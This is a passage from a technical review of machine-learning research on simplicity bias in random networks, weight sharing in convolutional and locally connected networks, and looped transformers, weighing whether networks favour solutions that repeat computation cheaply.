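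Valle-Pérez and colleagues sampled deeper networks, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, functions of seven binary inputs, so if all were equally likely, a sample would almost never contain the same one twice. In up to ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again. Ranked by frequency, the function in place $r$ had a probability close to

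$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

If this formula holds for all functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The sample covers at most ten, so the rest is extrapolation. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten the ordered list of its 128 outputs. All the frequent functions compressed well. Frequency also correlated with the size of the function's smallest logical expression, a measure closer than compressibility to the circuit size that matters for a network without weight sharing.

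### When a bias towards simplicity is too weak

A preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee that random networks usually compute simple ones, because complex functions are far more numerous. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of this preference by drawing the weights with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ between 1 and 8. Every network had ten layers of 40 neurons and used the nonlinearity tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew 100 million networks for each value of $\sigma_w$.

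About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. At $\sigma_w = 1$, each had a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$, so random networks were about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At $\sigma_w = 8$, nearly all the random networks were complex, even though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ (or $2^{83}$) times as likely as the average function. The average function has a probability of $2^{-128}$, so any particular simple function would appear only about once in $2^{45}$ draws.

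The difference persisted after training. The researchers trained networks from 1,000 starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks that started with $\sigma_w = 8$ made many more errors. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

This is relevant to Pope's llamas, where many unwanted possibilities compete with one plain solution. A penalty on each unwanted possibility favors the plain solution overall only if it exceeds the logarithm of their number. In the earlier calculation it does, because choosing among the llamas takes parameters too. In Mingard and colleagues' networks, drawing larger weights can change the outcome without changing the architecture or the functions it can express.

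### Which architectures make simplicity the default

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared many untrained architectures in *Neural Redshift*. They evaluated each random network on a regular grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output varied, what degree of polynomial was needed to represent it, and how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

Random ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine nonlinearities, the functions became much more complex as depth or weights grew. Residual connections brought the complexity close to the minimum for every nonlinearity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard range, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying internal signals together increased complexity, while the number of neurons per layer had no effect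 on it.

These results qualify premise 2. In a deep tanh network with large weights, randomly set layers scramble their input, and keeping the output simple requires carefully chosen weights. Leaving a layer idle therefore constrains the weights more than using it does. The opposite is true in residual networks, because each layer's input bypasses it. Transformers have residual connections and layer normalisation, and with random weights they too produced simple sequences, so premise 2 is better supported for them than for neural networks in general.

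All these experiments measure how simple a network's outputs are, not how much it computes to produce them. $P(f)$ is the total probability of all weight settings that compute $f$. An image generator that draws a lighthouse, but also draws and deletes a llama along the way, computes the same function as one that draws only the lighthouse, so both contribute to the same $P(f)$. Outputs that compress well can still take many steps to compute, and a small circuit can produce outputs that compress badly.

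The experiments don't isolate the effect of weight sharing either. One could draw random weights for a looped network and for an unshared network of the same depth and width, then compare how often each computes functions that need many repeated steps. This would complement Musat's negative result on random weights, which is about looped transformers that grow without limit.

### Infinitely wide networks

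Hänni's doubt about infinitely wide networks concerns what a bias towards simple outputs consists of. In the rough calculation by Hänni and Vaintrob mentioned earlier, the inputs are −1 or 1, and the network adds up fixed patterns, each of which is the parity of some subset of the inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 patterns. How readily the network uses a pattern depends only on how many inputs that pattern combines.

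A prior like this can favour smooth, regular functions, but it cannot make a function more likely because its computation reuses an intermediate result, which is how a small circuit saves gates. Hänni compares it to fitting a polynomial.

Mingard and colleagues point out that infinitely wide networks still reproduce many properties of ordinary ones, including low error on standard image datasets. Both observations can be true, since a learner may predict images well without finding a small circuit. So good generalisation, even by a network with random weights, isn't evidence that solutions that do little computation occupy large volumes of parameter space.

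### The volume around one trained network

The estimates by Scherlis and Belrose avoid one of these problems because they measure the volume around a particular trained network instead of adding up all the networks that compute the same function. Their estimate for Pythia 31M is the figure of about 1.2 billion bits mentioned earlier. Counting equivalent networks elsewhere in the space would reduce that number, but the obvious ones would reduce it very little. Reordering the neurons in a layer of 1,000 gives $1000!$ equivalent networks, which lowers the number by only about 8,500 bits.

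A local estimate could therefore distinguish two networks that give the same answers in different ways. Researchers could train one network to do a task directly and another to also compute and discard something irrelevant, until their outputs matched as closely as possible. Pope's argument predicts a smaller volume around the second network. But if the extra computation corrected errors, Murfet's example suggests the volume could be larger.

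## Sharing weights across an image

Image classifiers allow a direct test of weight sharing, because a convolutional network differs from a locally connected one only in using the same filters at every position. A dense network lacks both weight sharing and locality, the restriction of each output to nearby pixels.

Sharing also imposes a symmetry called translation equivariance. If an image moves one pixel to the right, a convolutional layer's outputs also move one pixel to the right, except near the edges. The network's final answer can still change, so to keep it the same, designers usually add pooling, which averages each filter's outputs over all positions. So when a convolutional network beats a locally connected one, the reason could be that it repeats an operation without extra parameters, or that its symmetry suits images.

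### Why dense networks need more examples

A wide enough dense network can imitate any convolutional one, so a theory of why it needs more data has to consider how it is trained. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, start from a symmetry of training. An image of $d$ pixels is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and rotating that space mixes the pixel values together. If the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, a dense network trained by ordinary gradient descent learns the rotated data exactly as well as the original.

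For example, suppose each image has a single nonzero pixel, which is 1 or −1, and the task is to report its sign. Because of the rotation symmetry, the network's prediction for a new image can depend only on that image's inner products with the training images. If none of the training images used the same pixel, these inner products are all zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half of new images use a pixel that no training image used, so the error rate is at least 1/4. A convolutional network that applies one weight to every pixel and adds up the results needs only one example to learn the right sign for that weight.

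The main theorem concerns images of $2d$ random numbers, each labeled by whether the squares of its first $d$ numbers add up to more than the squares of its last $d$. The number of examples needed to learn this task grows as $d^2$ for a dense network but doesn't depend on $d$ for a convolutional network. The $d^2$ bound holds for dense networks of any width and depth, with or without weight decay. The proof shows that the dense network must in effect be able to learn a family of rotated tasks, and specifying one of them takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers, or 499,500 when $d = 1{,}000$.

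Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, breaks the rotation symmetry but still treats all pixels as interchangeable. Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound for Adam, using the task of distinguishing two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them. In an image of 1,000 pixels, a dense network needs at least 100 examples to get its error below 1/8 with probability 7/8. A convolutional network that fits five examples has zero error with the same probability.

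The rotation symmetry also matters for Pope's argument. It applies to random weights before any training, so a function and its rotated versions all have the same probability $P(f)$. Comparing the two sums of squares takes $2d$ squarings, while a typical rotated version multiplies every pixel by every other and takes on the order of $d^2$ multiplications. A dense network with bell-curve weights, which shares no weights, is equally likely to compute either. Weight decay also penalizes them equally, because rotating the weights leaves their sum of squares unchanged. This holds only for differences that the first layer can absorb, but it shows that the number of operations isn't always a good guide to a function's parameter requirements.

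The number of bits is a better guide. All the rotated versions are equally likely and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each must take a number of bits that grows as $d^2$. In this case the symmetry is why the parameter count is high.

### One pattern in many places

Replacing a dense network with a convolutional one adds both locality and weight sharing. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp et al., 2024) separates their effects. Each image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the other patches contain only noise. The task is to determine the sign of the pattern, wherever it appears. All three networks have $k$ hidden units.

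| Network | Filter weights | Examples needed | With $k = d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | $d$ | at most $k+d$ | 200 |
| Locally connected | $kd$ | between $kd$ and $k(k+d)$ | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Dense | $k^2d$ | at least $k^2d$ | 1,000,000 |

These rates leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level. With these numbers, sharing and locality each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 50. In the locally connected network, the filter for a given patch learns only from the examples in which the pattern appears in that patch, about 100 out of 10,000. The dense network must also learn which pixels belong to the same patch.

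The number of examples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, as one would expect if the network had to learn each copy of the detector separately. But the proof again relies on symmetry. A locally connected network would learn just as well if we rotated the pixels of each patch differently, so what it learns about one patch doesn't help it with the others.

Mori and Weber find a similar factor in training time. In their model, a convolutional "teacher" network labels random inputs with $P$ positions, and two "student" networks, one convolutional and one locally connected, learn from a fresh example at every step. If the positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected student follows exactly the same learning curve as the convolutional one, but $P$ times more slowly. Locality has a smaller effect. With $D$ numbers at each position, the convolutional student needs a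 number of examples proportional to $D$ if its filters are the same size as the teacher's, and to $D \log D$ if they are larger.

In real photographs, though, different positions are correlated, and this can reverse the result. With four positions, a correlation of 0.5 and the same learning rate for both students, the locally connected student learned faster. When the labels are noisy, the convolutional student's final error grows with the correlation, but the locally connected student's doesn't. This is probably because correlated positions push the shared filter in the same direction, so a wrong label moves it further. When each student's learning rate is tuned to the length of training, the locally connected student does better in short runs and the convolutional student does better in long ones. Correlation doesn't change either network's parameter count, so the count can't predict which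 will do better.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compare convolutional networks, locally connected networks and transformers trained to predict the last symbol of artificial sentences generated by random grammars. The convolutional networks improved faster with more data than the transformers. The locally connected networks kept up with the convolutional ones at first, then slowed to roughly the transformers' rate, which suggests that the convolutional networks' later gains came from weight sharing.

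### The same prior with and without sharing

Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that removing weight sharing doesn't change the prior over functions for networks without pooling, in the limit of infinitely many filters per layer. So in this case, being able to repeat an operation without adding parameters isn't enough to make a network favour repeated operations.

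A network with one hidden layer and an image with two positions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough to see why. For a single filter $w$, the convolutional network computes

$$f(x) = a_1\,\phi(w x_1) + a_2\,\phi(w x_2),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the output weights. The locally connected network has separate filters $w_1$ and $w_2$ in place of $w$. Both networks have separate output weights for the two positions, drawn independently with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Now take two images, $x$ and $x'$, and average the product of their outputs over all random weights. For the convolutional network,

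$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(w x_1)\phi(w x'_1)] + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(w x_2)\phi(w x'_2)].$$

The terms that combine position 1 with position 2 contain the factor $\mathbb{E}[a_1a_2]$, which is zero. Each remaining term involves only one position, where a shared filter has the same distribution as a separate one, so the formula is the same for the locally connected network. When the output is a sum over very many filters, its values on any set of images are jointly Gaussian (a Gaussian process). These averages then determine the output's distribution, so the two networks have the same prior.

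Pooling forces $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be equal, so the combined terms no longer vanish and weight sharing affects the prior. Adding pooling to a locally connected network only rescales the prior, because the network's separate filters are unrelated.

In this limit, every function has the same $P(f)$ in both networks, even though the locally connected one stores more weights, so a Bayesian learner would make the same predictions with either. The error bound from the previous section is also the same, because it depends only on the probability of fitting the data. A network that can repeat an operation without storing more weights is therefore not necessarily more likely to repeat it than a network that stores separate weights for each repetition.

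Pope's premise 4 has no effect here because no filter has to take particular values. With an unlimited supply of random filters at every position, the network can fit the data by adjusting how much it relies on each of them. This is also the main limitation of the result, since practical networks have finitely many filters and do learn useful ones. Novak and colleagues compared the two kinds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly by networks that fit all of the training images:

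| Network | Infinitely wide, Bayesian | Finite, trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 58.9 | 54.5 |
| Convolutional without pooling | 67.1 | 75.2 |
| Convolutional with pooling | 77.4 | 85.2 |

By the theorem, an infinitely wide locally connected network also gets 67.1 per cent. The finite convolutional network without pooling did much better than that with a high learning rate, but reached only 66.7 per cent with a low one. Novak and colleagues saw no such gain in locally connected or dense networks, and they conjecture that equivariance is responsible for the convolutional network's gain. The infinite-width prior can't account for the advantage of sharing without pooling, which came from gradient descent or from the finite number of filters.

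### Penalising weights in a dense network

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, published in 2020, Behnam Neyshabur asked whether a dense network would discover something like convolution if training penalised its parameters. He first measured how much locality and sharing each contribute, using a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a deep one with eight. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10, after 4,000 passes through the training data, were:

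| Version | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 87.1% |
| Locally connected | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Dense | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about 4 points in the deep network and 1 point in the shallow one. Removing locality as well lowered it by a further 22 and 7 points, respectively. This is a weak test of the effect of saving parameters, though, because most of the shallow network's weights are in dense layers near the output, so sharing only reduced its total from 147 million parameters in the locally connected version to 138 million in the convolutional one.

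Neyshabur then trained the dense version of the shallow network with a method called β-LASSO, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, rather than of their squares, and sets small weights to zero at every step. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty changes when the weights are rotated. The absolute values of the weights (1, 0) sum to 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours few nonzero weights. Accuracy rose from 78.6 to 85.2 per cent, close to that of the locally connected version. The first-layer filters became local, each using a sparse sample of pixels from one neighbourhood, even though nothing in the method specifies which pixels are neighbours.

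The network learned locality but not weight sharing. The penalty doesn't favor sharing, because 1,024 identical copies of a filter add as much to the total as 1,024 different filters of the same size. This fits Pope's claim that an unshared network needs separate parameters for every copy.

A theorem in the same paper shows what it would take to benefit from identical copies. If a network has only $k$ distinct weight values of $b$ bits each, the bound on its generalisation error depends on

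$$kb + |d(g)|,$$

where $|d(g)|$ is the number of bits needed to describe which connection uses which value. With a general-purpose code, describing the 3×3 filter inside a dense layer of 1,048,576 weights takes roughly 205,000 bits. Almost all of them specify where the nonzero weights are and which of the nine values each one takes. A code that includes an instruction for sliding a filter across an image would need very few. Neyshabur concluded that encouraging weights to be similar doesn't help unless the pattern of sharing has a simple structure, and left the question for future work.

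*Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) addressed this question with a penalty that pushes weights towards equal values. On CIFAR-10, a dense network trained this way developed convolution-like filters and classified test images more accurately than β-LASSO did. The share of distinct values among the dense network's nonzero weights was close to that of a convolutional network. But this worked only with proximal gradient descent, which applies the penalty in a separate step. The weights didn't become shared when the researchers added the penalty to the error and used ordinary gradient descent.

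### Letting the copies drift apart

Another approach is to train a locally connected network and see whether its filters become similar. Ott and colleagues tried this in 2019 with small networks, shifting the training images by random amounts. On handwritten digits, the best locally connected network reached 99.2 per cent accuracy and the best convolutional one 99.3. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the figures were 73.2 and 77.4. The researchers concluded that sharing isn't necessary for good performance, which seems too strong given the 4-point gap on CIFAR-10.

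During training, filters at different positions became more alike if the images were shifted and less alike if they weren't. Neither rotating the images nor adding moderate amounts of noise had this effect. A network without built-in weight sharing can thus learn an approximate form of it from data with the right symmetry, but it needs more varied training examples.

Their results also show that equivariance by itself does little to help a network classify shifted images. Without shifted training images, the convolutional network classified only 44.5 per cent of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the locally connected one 43.3 per cent. Neither network used pooling, so the dense layer that received the filters' outputs had separate weights for every position. The same arrangement makes weight sharing irrelevant in Novak and colleagues' theorem.

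The gap between networks with and without weight sharing is larger for deeper networks and harder tasks. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021), Roman Pogodin and colleagues looked for substitutes for sharing that a brain could use, since neurons can't copy weights from one another. One was to show the network 16 shifted versions of each image. The other was to pause training occasionally and replace groups of filters with their average. For 3×3 filters, the averaging leaves nine separate groups in each layer, so the sharing is only partial.

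| Dataset | Convolutional | Locally connected | With 16 shifted versions | With averaging after every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 80.9% | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.2% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 38.6% | 29.6% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| ImageNet | 63.5% | 46.7% | not tested | 61.7% |

On ImageNet, the hardest of these datasets, with over a million training photographs, the locally connected network was almost 17 points behind. Averaging after every step recovered 15 of those points. Averaging every 10 steps gave 59.3 per cent, and averaging every 100 steps gave 54.5 per cent. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern was much the same on the smaller datasets, which had five runs each.

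In the averaging experiments, the network stored a separate weight for every position throughout and did as many multiplications as before. The improvement therefore can't come from storing fewer weights. It could still come from having fewer independent parameters, because training keeps some weights equal. Averaging also combines what the filters have learned at different positions, much as a shared filter does.

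According to *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026), brain-inspired learning methods in locally connected networks, which don't share weights, have generally scaled less well on demanding visual tasks than standard training in convolutional networks.

### Cheap repetition or symmetry?

These comparisons show that without weight sharing, a network usually needs more data or longer training to learn the same operation at many positions. They don't test whether an unshared network avoids computation, because the convolutional and locally connected versions do the same number of multiplications whatever they learn, and accuracy doesn't measure how many of those multiplications are useful.

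The extra parameters needed for separate copies and the lack of symmetry are both possible explanations, but they are hard to tell apart for images, because a function that treats every position alike repeats the same operation everywhere. One could try to separate them by scrambling the pixels of each patch in a different fixed order. A convolutional network would have as few parameters as before, but its symmetry would no longer match the images. It would probably lose most of its advantage, since one filter could no longer detect the same pattern in every patch. But Pope could accept that result, because the useful solution would no longer repeat one operation.

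A more informative experiment would keep the task of Lahoti and colleagues but make the pattern rare in some patches. A convolutional network should detect it there as well as anywhere else. If needing extra weights makes a separate copy less likely to be learned, a locally connected network should learn good detectors for the common patches and none for the rare ones, which examining each filter would show. The experiment could then be repeated with larger patterns, whose detectors need more weights, to see whether a pattern must appear more often in a patch before the network learns to detect it there. That result would support the idea that networks learn a copy only when its benefit justifies the extra weights. It wouldn't rule out the symmetry explanation, though, because a larger pattern also takes more examples to learn.

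Sharing weights across depth may more cleanly separate the effect of translation symmetry from other benefits of weight sharing. When a network repeatedly applies the same operation to its own output, the steps don't correspond to shifts of the image, so translation symmetry can't explain a benefit from sharing weights between them.

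## Sharing weights across steps of computation

A block of $k$ layers that runs $L$ times does $kL$ layers of computation with only $k$ layers of weights. Understanding how this affects learning requires comparing the looped network with two unlooped ones. A network of $k$ layers has the same number of parameters but does $1/L$ of the computation, while a network of $kL$ layers does the same computation with $L$ times the parameters. The deeper network can compute everything the looped one can, because training could in principle give every group of $k$ layers the same weights. If only the looped network learns a repeated computation, the difference must therefore come from how the networks learn.

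### A loop that learns parity

In 2022, Goel, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* that a network can learn as well as any efficient learning algorithm with a short description, using a number of shared weights that doesn't grow with the running time. Their main example is a harder version of the parity problem. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and its label indicates whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. With 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and gradient descent struggles to find the right one. But each labelled example gives an equation whose unknowns specify which positions are in the subset. Row reduction solves these equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. It needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, and a short program with a few loops can carry it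 out for any $d$.

The network stores the training examples in a dense memory layer, one per row. Its core is a five-layer network that takes a 3×3 patch of a grid as input. Convolution applies this core at every cell, and recurrence applies it again at every step. The grid serves as the tape of a Turing machine, which changes only the cell under its head, so applying one small rule at every cell carries out one step of the machine. The number of weights in the core depends on the machine's number of states, $s$. Without convolution the network would need a copy of the rule for each cell, and without recurrence a copy for each step.

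Gradient descent does only the clerical work here. It writes the examples into memory, while the shared weights keep their initial values. Chance finds the algorithm: one draws the shared weights at random from a small set of values, tests the result on held-out examples, and starts again if it does badly. A draw succeeds with probability at least

$$s^{-c s^2}$$

for some constant $c$. This is a share of weight settings, the quantity that Pope's argument is about, and it doesn't shrink when the machine runs longer. Goel and colleagues contrast it with a circuit for the same algorithm. The circuit grows with the running time, so the probability of drawing it at random would be exponentially small in the size of the dataset. Musat's negative result on random weights doesn't apply, because it concerns looped transformers that grow without limit, whereas this core has a fixed size.

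Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are far too large for practical use. For a machine with ten states, the core has layers 1,000 units wide and about three million weights. If each weight had to take one particular value out of ten, only one random draw in $10^{3{,}000{,}000}$ would succeed. Many of the weights may not need to be so exact, but no plausible correction makes random search feasible. The theorem shows that the number of parameters needed can be independent of running time, but not that gradient descent can find a loop by adjusting the shared weights.

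### Mazes, and layers that merge

Gradient descent does find some loops. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues in 2021, and Arpit Bansal and colleagues in 2022, trained recurrent convolutional networks on small mazes and found that they could solve larger, harder ones when run for more iterations, since a longer path mostly takes more repetitions of the same step. A network without weight sharing has no more layers to run, which is the weakness of unrolled loops that Hubinger described.

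In these networks the designer had already chosen the loop. Savarese and Maire (2019), in *Learning Implicitly Recurrent CNNs Through Parameter Sharing*, let training choose it. They built the weights of each layer $i$ from a common stock of $n$ templates:

$$W^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha^{(i)}_j\, T^{(j)}.$$

Training adjusts both the templates $T^{(j)}$ and the coefficients $\alpha^{(i)}_j$. Two layers perform the same operation if their coefficients agree up to scale.

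In one network, groups of six layers shared four templates, so all six layers in a group could have been different. After training on CIFAR-10, the layers in one group followed a nearly repeating pattern. Savarese and Maire replaced these six layers with a loop of two, which raised the error by only 0.02 per cent. In a deeper network with the same arrangement, similar patterns were visible after 5 of the 200 passes through the data. Ordinary convolutional networks showed no such similarity between layers.

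The difference in parameter count may explain this. A layer of 3×3 filters with 320 input and 320 output channels has 921,600 weights, and two separate layers are copies only if all of these match. If the layers share four templates, only four coefficients have to match. Weight decay can't have pulled the coefficients together directly, because Savarese and Maire didn't apply it to them.

Sharing also reduced accuracy only slightly. A 28-layer network with 36 million parameters had an error of 4.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 19.25 per cent on CIFAR-100. A version with one template per group, which forces all six layers of a group to do the same thing, had 12 million parameters and errors of 4.01 and 19.73 per cent.

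On a task with a natural loop, though, the network did best when it could form a loop but wasn't forced to. The task was to mark the shortest paths between two points on a grid with obstacles, and the distance between the points grew during training. A network with as many templates as layers learned faster than an ordinary one and adapted better to longer distances. A penalty that pushed all the layers into a single loop sped up the first phase of training but left the network unable to adapt to the later ones. Having as many templates as layers saves no parameters, so the advantage over the ordinary network probably came from the templates letting each layer benefit from what the others had learned.

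### Reasoning without more parameters

Researchers have made the two comparisons described above most carefully with transformers. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small ones on tasks that take many steps but few stored facts. One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers, another to follow a trail of 32 links back through a string of letters, and a third to solve school maths problems written in symbols. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The models had to give the answer at once, without writing out any working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

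| Task and looped model | Same parameters, no loop | Looped | Same computation, no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers (1 layer, 12 runs) | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Following 32 links (1 layer, 6 runs) | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Symbolic school maths (1 layer, 8 runs) | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Nested arithmetic (2 layers, 6 runs) | 7.5 | 78.0 | 34.8 |

In the first three tasks, the looped model does as well as an unlooped model with 6 to 12 times as many layers of weights. Needing separate weights for each step therefore didn't stop the unlooped model from learning a long computation.

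The last task fits Pope's argument better. With the same training budget and the same computation per answer, the unlooped model got less than half as many answers right as the looped model. A three-layer block run four times did better still, at 92.2 per cent, but a six-layer block run twice reached only 35.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that an unlooped network needs more examples because it has to search a much larger class of functions, in which the repeated procedure has no special status. Another possible reason is that a shared weight receives corrections from every run of the block, just as a convolutional filter receives them from every position. Both explanations predict that the unlooped network would learn more slowly, but they don't imply that it would settle on a solution with less computation once it had enough data.

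Some tasks also need fewer loops than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can determine whether one point in a graph of facts is reachable from another, using a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the distance between them. Each loop joins pairs of known paths, doubling their length. Ten loops cover a distance of about 1,000 links, and a network without weight sharing could do the same with about ten copies of the layer. The construction uses a simplified form of attention, and the transformer's width grows with the number of points.

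### Facts stay where the parameters are

Looping doesn't help a network store more facts. Zhu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, employer and three other attributes. The models memorised about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. One would expect something like this from Adler and Shavit's lower bound, which is based on the information that parameters must hold, however often the network uses them.

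The division is less clear for models trained on ordinary text. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a billion parameters and several smaller ones, looped and unlooped, on 250 billion tokens. They tested the models on recalling facts without supporting text, answering questions about a given passage, solving maths word problems, and what they call reasoning primitives, such as working out the value of $d$ from "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b".

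| Layers stored and runs | Recalled facts | Questions on a passage | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, 1 run | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, 1 run | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, 2 runs | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, 1 run | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, 6 runs | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Running four layers six times closes about half of the gap to the 24-layer model on facts and three quarters of it on maths, and it beats the 24-layer model on the primitives. Recall improves too, perhaps because finding a stored fact takes some computation. The results also depend on which layers are looped. Saunshi and colleagues tested a model that stored 12 layers but looped only the middle four, using the same amount of computation as the model that ran all 12 twice. It scored higher than that model on facts (11.0, almost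 matching the 24-layer model) but lower on maths (28.3).

They also obtained the benefit without a real loop, by keeping all 24 layers separate and adding a penalty that made each block of four layers resemble the next. The blocks reached a cosine similarity of about 0.98, which still leaves a difference of about a fifth of the weights' size. Recall of facts rose from 11.2 to 12.5, maths from 29.3 to 36.4 and the primitives from 47.5 to 57.2. This network stores as many parameters as the ordinary one, so the improvement came from the similarity between its layers. With a weaker penalty, the primitives score was 42.5, lower than the ordinary model's, so differences of a few points on this test may mean little.

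Experiments on larger looped models control for fewer factors. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight stored layers, four of which form a loop. When the loop runs 32 times, a forward pass goes through 132 layers. They compared an early version with an unlooped model that had the same number of parameters and was trained on the same 180 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the looped model solved 9 to 10 per cent and the unlooped one about 2 per cent. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the looped model scored 80.6 and the unlooped one 73.2.

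But the looped model did far more computation in training, about as much as an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters would. The comparison shows that more computation can improve a model without more parameters, but not whether separate layers would have used that computation better. After 800 billion tokens, the looped model scored 92.1 on SciQ with 8 runs and 93.5 with 32. It solved 35 to 42 per cent of GSM8K problems with 32 runs and none with one.

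Zhu and colleagues trained two looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run all their layers four times. The smaller one scored 82.4 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Qwen3-4B, an unlooped model with nearly three times the parameters, scored 59.6. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, the smaller Ouro scored 67.4 and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2. These results fit the pattern in the controlled experiments, but Ouro and Qwen3-4B also had different training data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to looping.

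### What another run is worth

Scaling laws put a number on the difference between a repeated block and a new one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* fits the error in predicting text, $E_{\text{text}}$, from 116 training runs with the formula

$$E_{\text{text}} = E_0 + A\,\bigl(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{loop}}\bigr)^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that run once, $N_{\text{loop}}$ is the number in the looped block, $r$ is the number of times that block runs, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. Running a block $r$ times would be as good as having $r$ different blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and the extra runs would be useless if it were 0.

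The fitted value is 0.46. A block that runs four times is therefore about as useful as 1.9 different blocks but takes as much computation as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an unlooped one with a billion. Looped models did worse than unlooped ones at every training budget in the study, and the gap was about the same in a pair of models trained with roughly twenty times the largest budget.

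The exponent depends on the loop's design, and it rose to 0.65 when the researchers gave the loop two parallel streams for carrying information from one run to the next. A power law can't hold for every number of runs, since with the original exponent a million runs would be worth 575 different blocks. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* treats the power law as an approximation within the tested range. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studies looped models that use only some of their parameters for each token, instead fits a formula in which the benefit of more runs approaches a finite limit.

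These laws measure how useful repetition is for predicting text, which depends heavily on knowing many different things. Running an old block again adds no room to store that knowledge, as a new block would, so an exponent below 1 isn't evidence that extra computation itself requires more parameters. For reasoning, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* found no consistent difference between looped and unlooped models of the same depth on maths problems or reasoning primitives. This result is weaker than the advantage Saunshi and colleagues reported, but the models may have had too little training to show one. The largest runs used 47 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as in Saunshi's experiments.

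### Chain of thought as a loop

An ordinary transformer that writes a chain of thought is also a looped network, since it reuses all its weights for each token. If a 24-layer model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, it can run up to 24,000 layers in sequence. Saunshi and colleagues describe chain of thought as a looped model that produces one token per loop, and they prove that a looped transformer can simulate $T$ steps of chain of thought with $T$ loops.

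A model that writes out its reasoning can find the parity of 1,000 digits by writing down the running result after each digit, so a longer string takes more tokens but no more weights. Longer reasoning can still require more parameters if it involves new kinds of steps. In a single forward pass, by contrast, even a question that combines two facts may require the second fact to be stored in a later layer than the first.

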